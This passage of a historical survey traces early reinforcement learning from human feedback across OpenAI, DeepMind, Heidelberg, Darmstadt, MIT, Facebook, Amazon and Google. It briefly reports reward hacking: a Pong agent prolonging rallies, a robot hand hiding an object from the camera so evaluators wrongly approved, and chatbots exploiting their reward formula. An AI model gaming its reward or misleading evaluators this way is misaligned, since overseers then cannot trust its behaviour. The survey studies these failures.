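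### Why the feedback had to continue

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered, using the program's answers instead of people's. The most important result was that the system learned poorly and sometimes behaved strangely if it got all the answers at the start of training. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

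The likely reason is that a beginner at Pong misses nearly every ball, so early clips can train the reward model to penalize misses but contain few examples of winning a point. As the policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the reward model's training data, where the model's predictions can be badly wrong. Leike and colleagues described the rallies as reward hacking, made possible by a model that predicted too much reward in unfamiliar situations. Fresh comparisons solve this problem because they come from the policy's current behavior.

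The 2017 system had no KL penalty. Its agents started with random behaviour, so there was nothing worth staying close to.

More feedback does not help when the people giving it misjudge what they see. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI's researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. The failure was a small example of a problem Christiano had expected with more capable systems.

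Other parts of the method mattered less consistently. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores for the robots, whose rewards vary widely in size, but neither was consistently better for Atari. Clip length made a large difference in the robot tasks. The system learned much less per answer from a single frame than from a clip, and showing people one or two seconds took little extra time because they needed a moment to understand the situation anyway.

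### What the team claimed as new

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. They replaced Akrour's whole attempts with short clips, and Wilson's automated expert with real people. They also gave up Wilson's matched starting states. The 2017 system had to take clips from whatever the policy was doing, so people often compared clips from quite different situations.

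Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had co-written a 2016 academic paper on learning a reward from scores, read drafts of the 2017 paper. It cites a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues on learning from preferences in dialogue, but nothing on machine translation or summarization.

The team claimed as its contribution that it had scaled human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour, and wrote that it had the first evidence that this could be done at a reasonable cost. Its figures support the point about cost. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari agent cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would therefore save little money. Because each comparison took only seconds and contractors without special expertise could make it, the team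 could ask for thousands, whereas Akrour's group had asked for a few dozen.

The work was arguably engineering rather than discovery, since both central ideas were already in the literature, but its success wasn't obvious in advance. The reward model and the policy learn at the same time, and errors in each affect the other. Jan Leike later wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't really work. He compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and which took many researchers several years to make stable. By his account, the Atari experiments needed many attempts and depended a good deal on Amodei's intuitions about tuning. The 2017 result was therefore more than a routine application of APRIL with bigger networks, though this doesn't show that another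 skilled team would have failed.

### Two laboratories, one origin

OpenAI and DeepMind were competitors, but both had RLHF in 2017 through joint work, which should be counted as one discovery. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI worked with Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind on one algorithm and one set of experiments. DeepMind announced the results on 12 June as the first from a collaboration, and OpenAI credited DeepMind's safety team in its own announcement a day later.

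The two laboratories might have reached the same result without collaborating. Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper on a related problem, agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, so his interest in scarce feedback did not depend on Christiano. But the joint paper cannot show what DeepMind would have done alone. It also gave both laboratories the same starting point, so later work that builds on it at one is not independent of such work at the other. People also moved between laboratories. Amodei had come to OpenAI from Google Brain, and Brown had gone to Google Brain by the time the conference version of the paper appeared.

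### A first attempt with language

Christiano thought language models were the most important place to try the method next. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and later language models, had not yet been released. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

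Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, but later estimated that his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The failed prototype suggests that the language models available in 2017 were too weak for reward learning to be of much use, even with a working method. The evidence for this is weak, because the prototype was a single quick attempt and could also have failed for other reasons, such as poor tuning or too little feedback.

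## Machine translation and summarization research in Heidelberg and Darmstadt

By 2016, researchers in machine translation and summarization were training models with reinforcement learning, using automatic scores as rewards, mainly BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. In ordinary training, a translation model learns to predict the next word of a human translation from the human's previous words, but in use it has to predict from its own previous words. Reinforcement learning trained the model on its own output and directly improved the score that researchers would later use to judge it.

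Both scores require a human-written reference text for every training example, and both are unreliable for single texts. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that ROUGE ranks summarization systems fairly reliably when averaged over many documents, but reinforcement learning rewards one summary at a time. For individual summaries, they found a correlation of only about 0.3 between ROUGE and human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not get good ratings from people.

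A group at Heidelberg University worked mainly on the problem that reference texts are expensive to produce. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt built on the Heidelberg work and also tried to replace ROUGE with a metric that better matched human opinion.

### One judgment per translation

Writing a reference translation takes a professional, but an ordinary user can often tell whether a translation is good. But users see only one translation of each sentence, and nobody tells the system what a correct one would have been. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where gamblers find out only what their own pull paid.

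In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy applied the idea to an older, non-neural kind of translation system, work they had presented at a conference in 2015. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues studied how fast several versions of the method learn. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler extended it to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (April 2017). All three papers predate the June 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

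In the most successful neural version, the system draws a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ from its own probabilities, receives a score $r$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\,(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes this translation more likely, $\gamma$ sets the size of the step, and $\bar r$ is the average score so far. If the average is 0.30, a translation that scores 0.50 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.10 becomes less likely. Without the average, the system would also take a small step towards the bad translation. Subtracting the average improved the results by about one point on the 0-to-100 BLEU scale.

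Kreutzer and her co-authors started with a French-to-English system trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. Training only on a score for each sentence raised BLEU by up to 4.1 points on the news texts and 5.9 on the talks. Training on human translations of the news texts raised it by about 6.1 points, so the scores provided about two-thirds of the benefit. The system lost about 2 points on parliamentary text after training on scores, compared with more than 4 after training on human translations.

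A program computed all of these scores by comparing each translation with a reference translation that the learner had no access to. The experiments therefore showed that a translation system can learn from scores, but not that it can learn from scores given by people.

The Heidelberg group also tried learning from comparisons, a year before Christiano and colleagues published their own comparison-based method. Sokolov and colleagues had the system produce two translations, one from its usual probabilities and one from reversed probabilities, which favour translations it normally rates as bad. If the simulated user preferred the second, the system made its own ranking of the two less likely. This version reached its best result after 115,000 rounds, compared with 370,000 for the version that used scores, and gained about 0.8 of a possible 1.8 BLEU points. Comparisons worked less well in the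 neural system, where they added at most 1.8 points on news and almost nothing on TED talks.

These systems had no reward model. They used each judgment for a single update and then discarded it. This partly explains why they needed so many judgments, whereas Christiano and colleagues could train an Atari agent with 5,500.

By July 2017, the topic had its own competition, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) described in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Entrants' systems received product descriptions from an online service, submitted translations and got scores in return.

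### Simulated raters and real customers

People give less consistent feedback than a program does. In a July 2017 paper from the University of Maryland, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber tried to find out how much this would matter. The paper opens by calling translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", years before that phrase became the usual name for the technique.

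They had no human raters either, so they took an automatic score between 0 and 1 for each translation and distorted it in ways typical of people. They rounded it, because people give stars rather than decimals. They added random noise based on 7,200 translations that had each been rated by several online workers. A translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one worker. They also imitated harsh and generous raters by raising the score to a power. For a very harsh rater, they used a power of 4, which turns 0.3 into about 0.008.

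The translation system still improved by at least one point when the rating was only good or bad. Noise at the level found in human ratings reduced the improvement by about 30%, and the harshest rater reduced it by up to 35%. Nguyen and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, the same algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games. Its second network, the critic, predicts the final score of an unfinished translation. This makes training steadier, but the rater still has to score every translation.

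Random noise of this kind averages out over many ratings, but real users may be rating something other than the translation. Julia Kreutzer of the Heidelberg group found this during an internship at eBay, which showed Spanish-speaking customers product titles translated from English and invited them to give one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles.

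Training on the star ratings did not improve the translations. When the team shuffled the ratings at random, the BLEU score was the same. Training only on five-star translations seemed to help a great deal, but training on a random selection of the same size helped about as much, so the improvement came from the product titles rather than the customers' ratings.

The team then asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles. The experts' ratings had no correlation with the customers' ratings, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Customers gave one star to a translated title for a packet of bean seeds, while the experts gave it 4.7. The customers may have been judging the picture, the product or their purchase.

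A reward model trained on the star ratings also failed. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on automatic scores. It also rated translations with major errors far too highly. Training a translation system partly on its predictions raised the system's predicted reward but not its BLEU score. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit this kind of failure, but it could not have made up for a reward model that had learned so little.

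Customers' searches were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded translations of that title that contained the search words. For example, a person who searches for a bicycle *candado* (lock) should see that word in the title rather than *cerradura*, another word for lock. The share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%. The team had to combine this reward with training the system to imitate earlier translations, because otherwise it would have produced only search words.

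Kreutzer and colleagues counted this as a success, but the gain was small. Imitating the earlier translations without any feedback had already raised the share to 63%, and the search reward added only about 0.1 BLEU points.

### A reward model from 800 translations

The eBay ratings might have failed because customers were careless or because human judgments of translations are generally too inconsistent. To find out, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler recruited 30 university students fluent in German and English for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Sixteen of them rated 800 English translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. The other fourteen saw the same translations in 400 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better one or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each student's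 judgments were consistent.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was initially similar for ratings (0.23) and choices (0.24). Putting each person's ratings on a common scale, to correct for strict and generous raters, raised agreement to 0.28. After the researchers also dropped the least consistent raters, agreement among the remaining eight was 0.51. Dropping inconsistent people from the group that made choices left five, with an agreement of 0.39.

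The team then trained two reward models, which it called reward estimators. One learned to predict a translation's average rating, and the other used the Bradley–Terry model to learn from the choices. Each then scored new translations, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores to adjust the translation system.

| How the team trained the system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 27.0 |
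| Directly on the 800 human ratings | 27.5 |
| With a reward model trained on choices | 27.8 |
| With a reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| With unlimited automatic scores from references | 32.5 |

The reward model roughly doubled the benefit of the ratings, because it could score any number of new translations. A reward model trained on automatic scores for the same 800 translations reached 28.2, hardly better than the one trained on people's ratings, so human inconsistency was not the main limit.

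To keep the reward models from memorizing a collection of only 800 translations, the team also trained them on about 90,000 others with automatic scores. The main results include no reward model trained only on the automatically scored translations, so it is unclear how much the students contributed to the gain of 1.1 points. The team measured success with BLEU and two other automatic scores and did not ask people whether the new translations were better.

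The researchers concluded that five-point ratings are easier to learn from than pairwise choices. This went against a common belief that people find comparisons easier, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. The students did find choosing slightly easier. But the experiment favoured ratings to some extent, since 400 choices contain less information than 800 five-point ratings. Which method works better may also depend on the task, as it did in the 2017 experiments.

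Two years later, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) criticized Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues for promoting comparisons without testing their reliability. This criticism is not quite fair to Ziegler and colleagues, who had reported how often they agreed with one another.

Unlike the team behind the 2017 system, Kreutzer's Heidelberg group also collected all its ratings beforehand, because a company would want to test a new translation system before showing it to customers. As in the Pong experiment without fresh comparisons, the risk was that the policy would change so much that the reward model could no longer score it accurately.

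As a precaution, the team made the system sample more cautiously during training by using a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of possible next words and then rescales them, so if two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, they become about 94% and 6%. The system therefore mostly produced translations close to its first choice, where the reward model was more reliable. A KL penalty serves a similar purpose.

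### Summaries for one reader

The Darmstadt group aimed to reduce the number of judgments the Heidelberg method needed. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) calculated that the method needed at least hundreds of thousands of rounds to get close to the best result, even with a simulated user who never made mistakes. They thought this was because the method tended to request judgments on pairs that differed greatly in quality, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but is a slow way to find the best, and because it used each judgment only once.

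Their system, APRIL, shares its name with the 2012 robot-learning method of Akrour and colleagues, whose paper they did not cite. It produces a 100-word summary of about ten news articles on one topic by picking sentences from them. The work has two phases:

1. The user compares pairs of summaries, and the system fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. It chooses the summaries whose quality it is least certain about.
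2. A reinforcement learning algorithm builds thousands of summaries, and the fitted model rewards each one according to its rank among the possible summaries. A summary that beats 90% of the others gets a reward of 0.9.

Only the first phase takes up the user's time. The phases are separated as in RLHF, but on a much smaller scale. The score is a weighted sum of 200 features based on pairs of words, combined with a formula from earlier research to make up for the small number of answers. The policy learns to summarize a single set of articles and starts again for the next.

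With APRIL, ten comparisons from a perfect simulated user raised a ROUGE score from 0.372 to 0.410 on one standard collection. The Heidelberg method reached 0.392 after 100 comparisons. APRIL also did better when the simulated user made mistakes. These figures are partly circular because the simulated user also based its choices on ROUGE. Seven people then compared summaries from the two methods on three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's every time, but the comparisons used to produce those summaries still came from the simulated user.

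In a longer study, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), Gao, Meyer and Gurevych collected comparisons from real users. Ten rounds with a user were enough for their system to produce better summaries than the Heidelberg method or systems without interaction. They wanted a separate model for each topic and reader because Lee Harvey Oswald matters in a summary of the Kennedy assassination but much less in one about Kennedy's childhood, and a newcomer needs different facts from a specialist. They thought a single model might work for translation but would suit hardly anyone in summarization.

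### A reward model for summaries in general

In September 2019, the same three researchers and others at Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in Israel tried a single reward model after all. Böhm and colleagues used ratings that Arun Chaganty and two colleagues had published in 2018. The ratings covered five summaries of each of 500 news articles, one written by a person and four by different systems. Five online workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale, and Böhm's team treated the average rating as the summary's true quality.

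The team tried two ways of fitting a reward model. One predicts the rating of each summary. The other turns the ratings into comparisons, so that five summaries of an article form ten pairs, and the higher-rated summary in each pair counts as preferred. The model learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in RLHF, although nobody had directly compared two summaries.

The reward model uses BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, to convert the article and the summary into two lists of numbers. A small neural network then turns these into one score. The team trained only the small network, because 2,500 summaries seemed too few to adjust a model as large as BERT. Unlike ROUGE, the reward model needs no human-written summary for comparison.

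| Reward | Correlation with human ratings | Share of summaries identified as good that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% |
| Learned, with an older text encoder | 0.32–0.35 | 48–50% |
| Learned, with BERT | 0.51 | 56% |

The learned rewards in the table come from the comparison method, which did slightly better than predicting ratings. This does not contradict the Heidelberg result, because Kreutzer's group compared two ways of asking people, while Böhm's team compared two ways of using the same ratings. The choice of text encoder made a much bigger difference. Without a pretrained language model, the learned reward was only a little better than ROUGE. A team with the same data a few years earlier would therefore probably have had a much weaker reward model.

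Böhm's team used the reward in two summarization systems. In both, reinforcement learning trained only the part that selects sentences. One system copies the selected sentences into the summary and is trained anew for each article. The other passes them to a second network, which was trained by ordinary imitation to rewrite them.

After each sentence it selects, the rewriting system gets a reward equal to the change in the reward model's score. If adding a sentence raises a draft's score from 0.40 to 0.55, the reward is 0.15. Adding a sentence that repeats earlier content may lower the score, so the system learns to avoid repetition.

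The team ran small human evaluations of both systems. Five people rated the copying system's summaries of 30 articles, and those of two rival systems, from 1 to 3. Its summaries averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for the rivals, and were the best for 70% of the articles. The learned reward may not explain the whole difference, because the systems also differed in other ways, and the team had given its own a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

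The test of the rewriting system was cleaner because the team trained the same design with both ROUGE and the learned reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles. The system trained with the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the one trained with ROUGE. It produced the better summary for 75% of the articles, while the ROUGE-trained system did so for 15%. As expected, the ROUGE-trained system had higher ROUGE scores, so ROUGE ranked the two systems in the opposite order from the raters. Six of its 20 summaries contained repetition, compared with two from the other system.

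Neither reward eliminated false statements. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time, but the system's summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Reinforcement learning did not train the rewriting network, so even a perfect reward model could not have taught it to avoid such mistakes.

Böhm's team thus had the first two parts of the five-part recipe working with real human ratings, and human judges confirmed the results. The team used a pretrained language model in the reward model but not in the policy, and applied no KL penalty. It still worked on only one task, but suggested extending the idea to translation, sentence simplification and dialogue.

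### Funders, motives and citations

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, supported both groups. Amazon's development centre in Germany also helped fund the Heidelberg papers of 2016 and 2017, and a German-Israeli programme helped pay for Böhm's work. The US National Science Foundation funded Nguyen's project in Maryland, and one of his co-authors had an Amazon research award.

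The stated motives were practical. The translation researchers wanted to replace expensive reference translations with cheap judgments and to adapt systems to individual users. Nguyen and colleagues hoped this would also help with languages that translation research had neglected. The Darmstadt researchers wanted summaries that people would like better. None presented their method as a way to make advanced AI safe.

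The Heidelberg papers of 2015 to April 2017 came too early to cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Nguyen's paper came out only a month after that one, and its discussion of related work does not mention it. The eBay paper of April 2018 does not list it in its references.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler listed Christiano and colleagues' paper with Knox and Stone's TAMER as earlier work on learning from human rewards, and noted that none of this work had systematically studied how reliable the feedback was. They also wrote that they were "following" Christiano and colleagues when they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the students' choices. This direct influence applies to the less successful of their two reward models. The Heidelberg group also had another source for the idea of estimating rewards. In 2017, Carolin Lawrence and colleagues in the group had used doubly robust estimation,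 a statistical technique that predicts scores for translations that no user has rated.

In their 2018 APRIL paper, Gao and colleagues mentioned the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues once, citing its Atari agents as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning. The paper has closer ties to the older academic field, as they cited the survey by Wirth and colleagues for the general approach and thanked Wirth and Fürnkranz for their comments. Their longer 2019 paper discusses the 2017 work in more detail.

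Böhm and colleagues did not cite Christiano's 2017 paper. They almost certainly knew of it, since three of the six authors, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, had cited it in both of their earlier papers. They cited the Heidelberg group on bandit feedback, and both that group and APRIL on learning from preferences.

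## Dialogue research at MIT, Google, Facebook and Amazon

A reference text gives at least a rough idea of what a good output looks like in translation and summarization, but not in conversation. Someone who mentions a baseball player could get a good reply about his team, his last game or baseball films. Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) explained in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* that a valid reply may share neither words nor meaning with the reference. Researchers still reported BLEU and ROUGE for chatbots because they had no clear alternative.

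Models trained to imitate recorded conversations have a different problem. They overuse replies such as "sounds good", which are common in the data because they fit almost anything. These replies make conversations short and dull.

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at MIT, Facebook, Amazon and Google tried to improve chatbots using people's reactions, comments and ratings. The MIT group relied most on reinforcement learning. It also used a KL penalty, which its lead researcher, Natasha Jaques, had first tried in melody generation.

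### The KL penalty in Sequence Tutor

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a small neural network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Jaques was then at Google Brain and MIT. The network's melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers wanted to use reinforcement learning to correct such faults without losing what the network had learned from the songs. Earlier researchers in translation and dialogue had also started from a pretrained model, but reinforcement learning then overwrote what the model had learned.

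Jaques and her co-authors kept an unchanged copy of the pretrained network and penalized the new policy for drifting away from it. The policy $q$ should maximize

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{KL}[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of notes, $r$ is its reward, $p$ is the unchanged copy, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $c$ sets how strict the penalty is. Multiplying the formula by $c$ gives the average of the penalized reward that OpenAI used for language models in 2019, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

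The idea came from control theory, where researchers had studied "KL control" since at least 2007. In KL control, an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior policy. One method from 2015 used a prior that chose every action equally often. Jaques and colleagues said they were the first to use KL control with deep learning to improve a model pretrained on data.

The rewards came from rules the team wrote, based on a textbook of composition, rather than from human judgments. For example, repeating a note too often lost 100 points, and a melody with a single highest note gained 3. In the version that performed best overall, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6% to 74%. Another network was trained on the rules alone, without the penalty for departing from the original network, and the original network rated its notes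 about as unlikely as random ones. Human judgments were used only in the final evaluation, where crowd workers compared pairs of melodies and preferred all three versions of the method to the original network.

In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, the penalty was not enough to stop the network from exploiting the reward. The network repeated a single letter, such as the C for carbon, and the researchers had to add rules against this. Even then, it favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms.

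By November 2016, researchers had combined a pretrained sequence model, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The main missing part of preference-based fine-tuning was a reward learned from human judgments, which Christiano and colleagues made the focus of their paper seven months later.

### Rewards from users' reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (July 2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT used the penalty to train chatbots on conversations with real people. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and, over several months, collected 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on this fixed collection so that they could test each one before the public talked to it. A bot that learns while people use it may pick up bad behaviour, and the team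 cited a Microsoft chatbot that had become notorious within 24 hours in 2016.

Reinforcement learning is harder with a fixed collection of conversations. The team used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward to expect after each possible next word, here from a vocabulary of 20,000. Suppose two words both have a true value of 1.0, but the estimates are 0.7 and 1.4. The algorithm picks the second word because its value is overestimated. If the bot were still talking to people, it would use the word, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. With a fixed collection, the error remains and affects other estimates. The KL penalty helps because it keeps the bot close to ordinary language, which the collection covers better. The team also made several estimates with random parts of the network switched off and used the lowest.

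The reward was a formula with seven parts of roughly equal weight:

- how positive the user's messages were, according to a program trained on emojis in tweets;
- whether their tone improved during the conversation;
- how long the conversation lasted;
- how many words the user typed;
- how often the user typed "ha";
- how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message;
- whether the bot asked a question.

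The team called most of these implicit preferences, which users reveal without being asked for a judgment. The formula corresponds only loosely to the first part of the recipe, since nobody trained a reward model on people's judgments of the replies.

For the evaluation, 90 crowd workers talked to the bots and rated them on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The three methods without a KL penalty averaged totals of 10.6 to 11.9 out of 35, while the three with one averaged 14.0 to 14.7. Without the penalty, a bot trained by plain Q-learning exploited the reward by asking a question in every reply and always using the maximum of 30 tokens, which produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The bots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful, probably because users had responded well to such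 replies in the collected conversations.

In the most important comparison, which appears in a footnote, the bots trained by reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions than the original pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues thought the reward did not fully capture what makes a good conversation. Another of their results supports this view, since the bot that earned the most reward in its ten best conversations had the lowest ratings of the three trained with a KL penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using the KL penalty, but not for replacing people's judgments with reactions like these.

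The team nevertheless argued that asking people to state their preferences explicitly "does not scale", and cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an example of feedback by pressing a button. Users of the MIT website could vote replies up or down but seldom did, even though the team had told them to. The team also trained eight bots, each on one type of reward. The bot trained on votes had a total rating of 13.0, the third lowest, while the one trained on positive sentiment had the highest, 15.4.

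This is weak evidence against explicit feedback, because the margins of error (about 1.5 points either way) overlap. The experiment also did not test the 2017 method, in which contractors had to answer every question and a reward model extended their answers to new behaviour. The result suggests instead that people who are mainly there to do something else give too few explicit ratings, or poor ones. Kreutzer and her co-authors found something similar at eBay, where customers' searches were more useful than their star ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty later in 2019, they combined it with comparisons by paid labelers.

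### Learning from comments at Facebook

Facebook's researchers wanted bots to learn from what people say in ordinary conversation. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, worked with a bot that answered questions about films and received feedback on each answer. They compared three ways of learning:

1. In reward-based imitation, the bot learns to repeat answers that earned a reward and ignores the rest.
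2. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also makes wrong answers less likely.
3. In forward prediction, the bot learns to predict the teacher's comment. If the bot says that Billy Madison acted in *Licence to Kill* and the teacher replies that the answer is Timothy Dalton, the bot has to learn something about the film to predict that reply.

In simulations with a scripted teacher, imitation did about as well as REINFORCE, as long as the bot sometimes tried random answers. Forward prediction was unstable. In one simulation, accuracy fell from 100% to 30%, recovered and fell again. Once the bot was nearly always right, it received almost no corrections, so it learned to predict the same comment whatever it had answered. Random answers also fixed this by bringing corrections back into the data.

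For the test with real people, the team first trained a bot on 1,000 questions with known answers. Crowd workers then wrote comments on the bot's answers to another 10,000 questions.

| Training on the 10,000 further questions | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Rewards for all correct answers | 37.5% |
| Comments | 35.8% |
| Comments, combined with imitating the first 1,000 answers | 43.1% |
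| Comments and rewards, combined in the same way | 44.1% |

Rewards added little once the bot could learn from comments. A comment can contain the right answer, whereas a missing reward at most rules out a wrong one. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* describes this work as reinforcement learning in which a human partner supplied the reward. But in the test with real people, the rewards came from a list of known answers, and the team did not use the REINFORCE algorithm.

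*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended forward prediction to casual conversation. The researchers objected to asking unpaid users for numerical scores because doing so interrupts a normal chat. Their "self-feeding chatbot" instead estimates from the user's latest message whether the user is satisfied. A message like "What are you talking about?" suggests dissatisfaction. If the user seems satisfied, the bot saves the user's message as an example to imitate. Otherwise it apologizes and asks what it should have said, then learns to predict the user's answer.

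Only the satisfaction estimate relied on ratings, and 1,000 rated examples were enough to make it fairly accurate. The bot's own uncertainty predicted its mistakes much less accurately, partly because several different replies often suit the same conversation.

The team tested how often the bot could pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates. With 20,000 human conversation examples, adding the bot's own conversations and the corrections raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full set of 131,000 examples, the same additions raised it only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Like any comparison with a reference text, the test can count a good reply as wrong, because the other 19 candidates may include good replies. The researchers did not have people judge whether the improved bot was better to talk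 to.

They also tried training the bot on its own replies, keeping only those that seemed to satisfy the user. This reduced accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%. Imitating selected outputs, a possible simple substitute for reinforcement learning, did not work with a bot this weak and a filter this crude.

### A learned evaluator at Amazon

Yi and colleagues came closer to RLHF. Several of them worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and their data came from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for the public. Crowd workers read more than 15,000 of these conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, namely whether it was comprehensible, whether it was on topic, whether it was interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation. The team used these questions because workers could answer them much faster than they could rate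 coherence and engagement directly.

The team then trained a neural network to predict the answers. Its predictions had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with separate human ratings of individual replies. This evaluator was effectively a reward model, though it was not called one, and the team used it in two ways.

The first was reranking, in which the chatbot produced 15 candidate replies and a second small network chose one using the evaluator's four scores. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the team trained the second network to prefer candidates with higher BLEU scores, even though they had explained why BLEU is poorly suited to conversation.

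The second was to train the chatbot itself to get better scores. The quantity to minimize was, in simplified form,

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation loss} - \lambda \times \text{evaluator's score}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 10. Normally, a chatbot has to commit to particular words before an evaluator can score them, and ordinary training cannot pass a correction back through that choice, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning. Yi and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the evaluator a blend of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities. If the chatbot gave "film" a 70% chance and "book" 30%, the evaluator received a mixture of the two in those proportions. The imitation loss kept the chatbot close to real conversations, much as a KL penalty would.

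Four people rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Training with the evaluator | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Reranking | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Training with the evaluator made little difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from using it to choose among finished replies. Even the best version scored below the middle of the scale. The original chatbot was a small network without large-scale pretraining, so it may have produced few good replies to choose from.

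### Ratings in LaMDA

Google applied ratings to a far stronger model, LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of web text and public conversations. Crowd workers talked to the model about any topic, and other workers judged whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. The team needed all three labels because, in an earlier evaluation, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% for sensibleness.

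For safety, workers held another 8,000 conversations, in some of which they deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. Other workers checked the results against rules on topics such as violence, medical advice and slurs.

The team then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings, such as 1 for sensible or 0 for not sensible, from a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality. The same network could thus both write replies and judge them. The researchers used its judgments at two stages.

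**Choosing a reply.** LaMDA writes several candidates and discards those it predicts to be unsafe. It ranks the rest by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

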